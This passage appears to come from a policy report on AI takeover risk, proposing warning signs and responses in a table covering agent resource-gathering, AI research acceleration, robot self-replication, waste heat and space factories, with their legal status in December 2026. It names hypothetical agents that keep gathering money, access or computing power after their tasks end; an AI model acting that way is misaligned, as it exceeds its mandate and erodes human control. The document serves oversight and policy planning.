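A useful warning sign has to change early and be hard to fake. Growth in the number of robots is not enough by itself. Humanoid shipments are on course to triple in 2026, but from such a small base that the increase is little evidence of runaway industry. The same growth would be much more alarming if robots were making most of the parts for other robots. The thresholds below are suggestions for when to investigate, and no government has adopted them.

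| Stage | Measurable sign | Possible response | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and motives | Agents keep gathering money, access or computing power after their tasks end | Withdraw the model and investigate its training | California and the EU require reports of some serious incidents; New York will from January 2027 |
| Growth in ability | AI research keeps accelerating without a matching increase in chips or staff | Cap training and monitor large groups of chips | No general cap; MIRI's treaty is a draft |
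| Control of production | The number of people needed to keep AI running falls from millions to thousands | Require trained human staff and manual controls at power stations and chip factories | No law written for this purpose |
| Replication | Robots make most of the parts for new robots, and their number doubles within a year | Require permits for further growth | Plan A's cap is only a proposal |
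| Energy and heat | Waste heat reaches 1 watt per square metre, 25 times the present level | Limit total heat or move industry into space | Climate treaties limit greenhouse gases only |
| Human resistance | Cities would run out of food or power before AI systems ran out of spare parts | Keep larger stocks and practise running essential services without AI | General emergency planning rules |
| Expansion into space | A factory beyond Earth makes most of its own equipment | Require international approval before it makes a copy | Governments must supervise their companies; some national laws allow mining |
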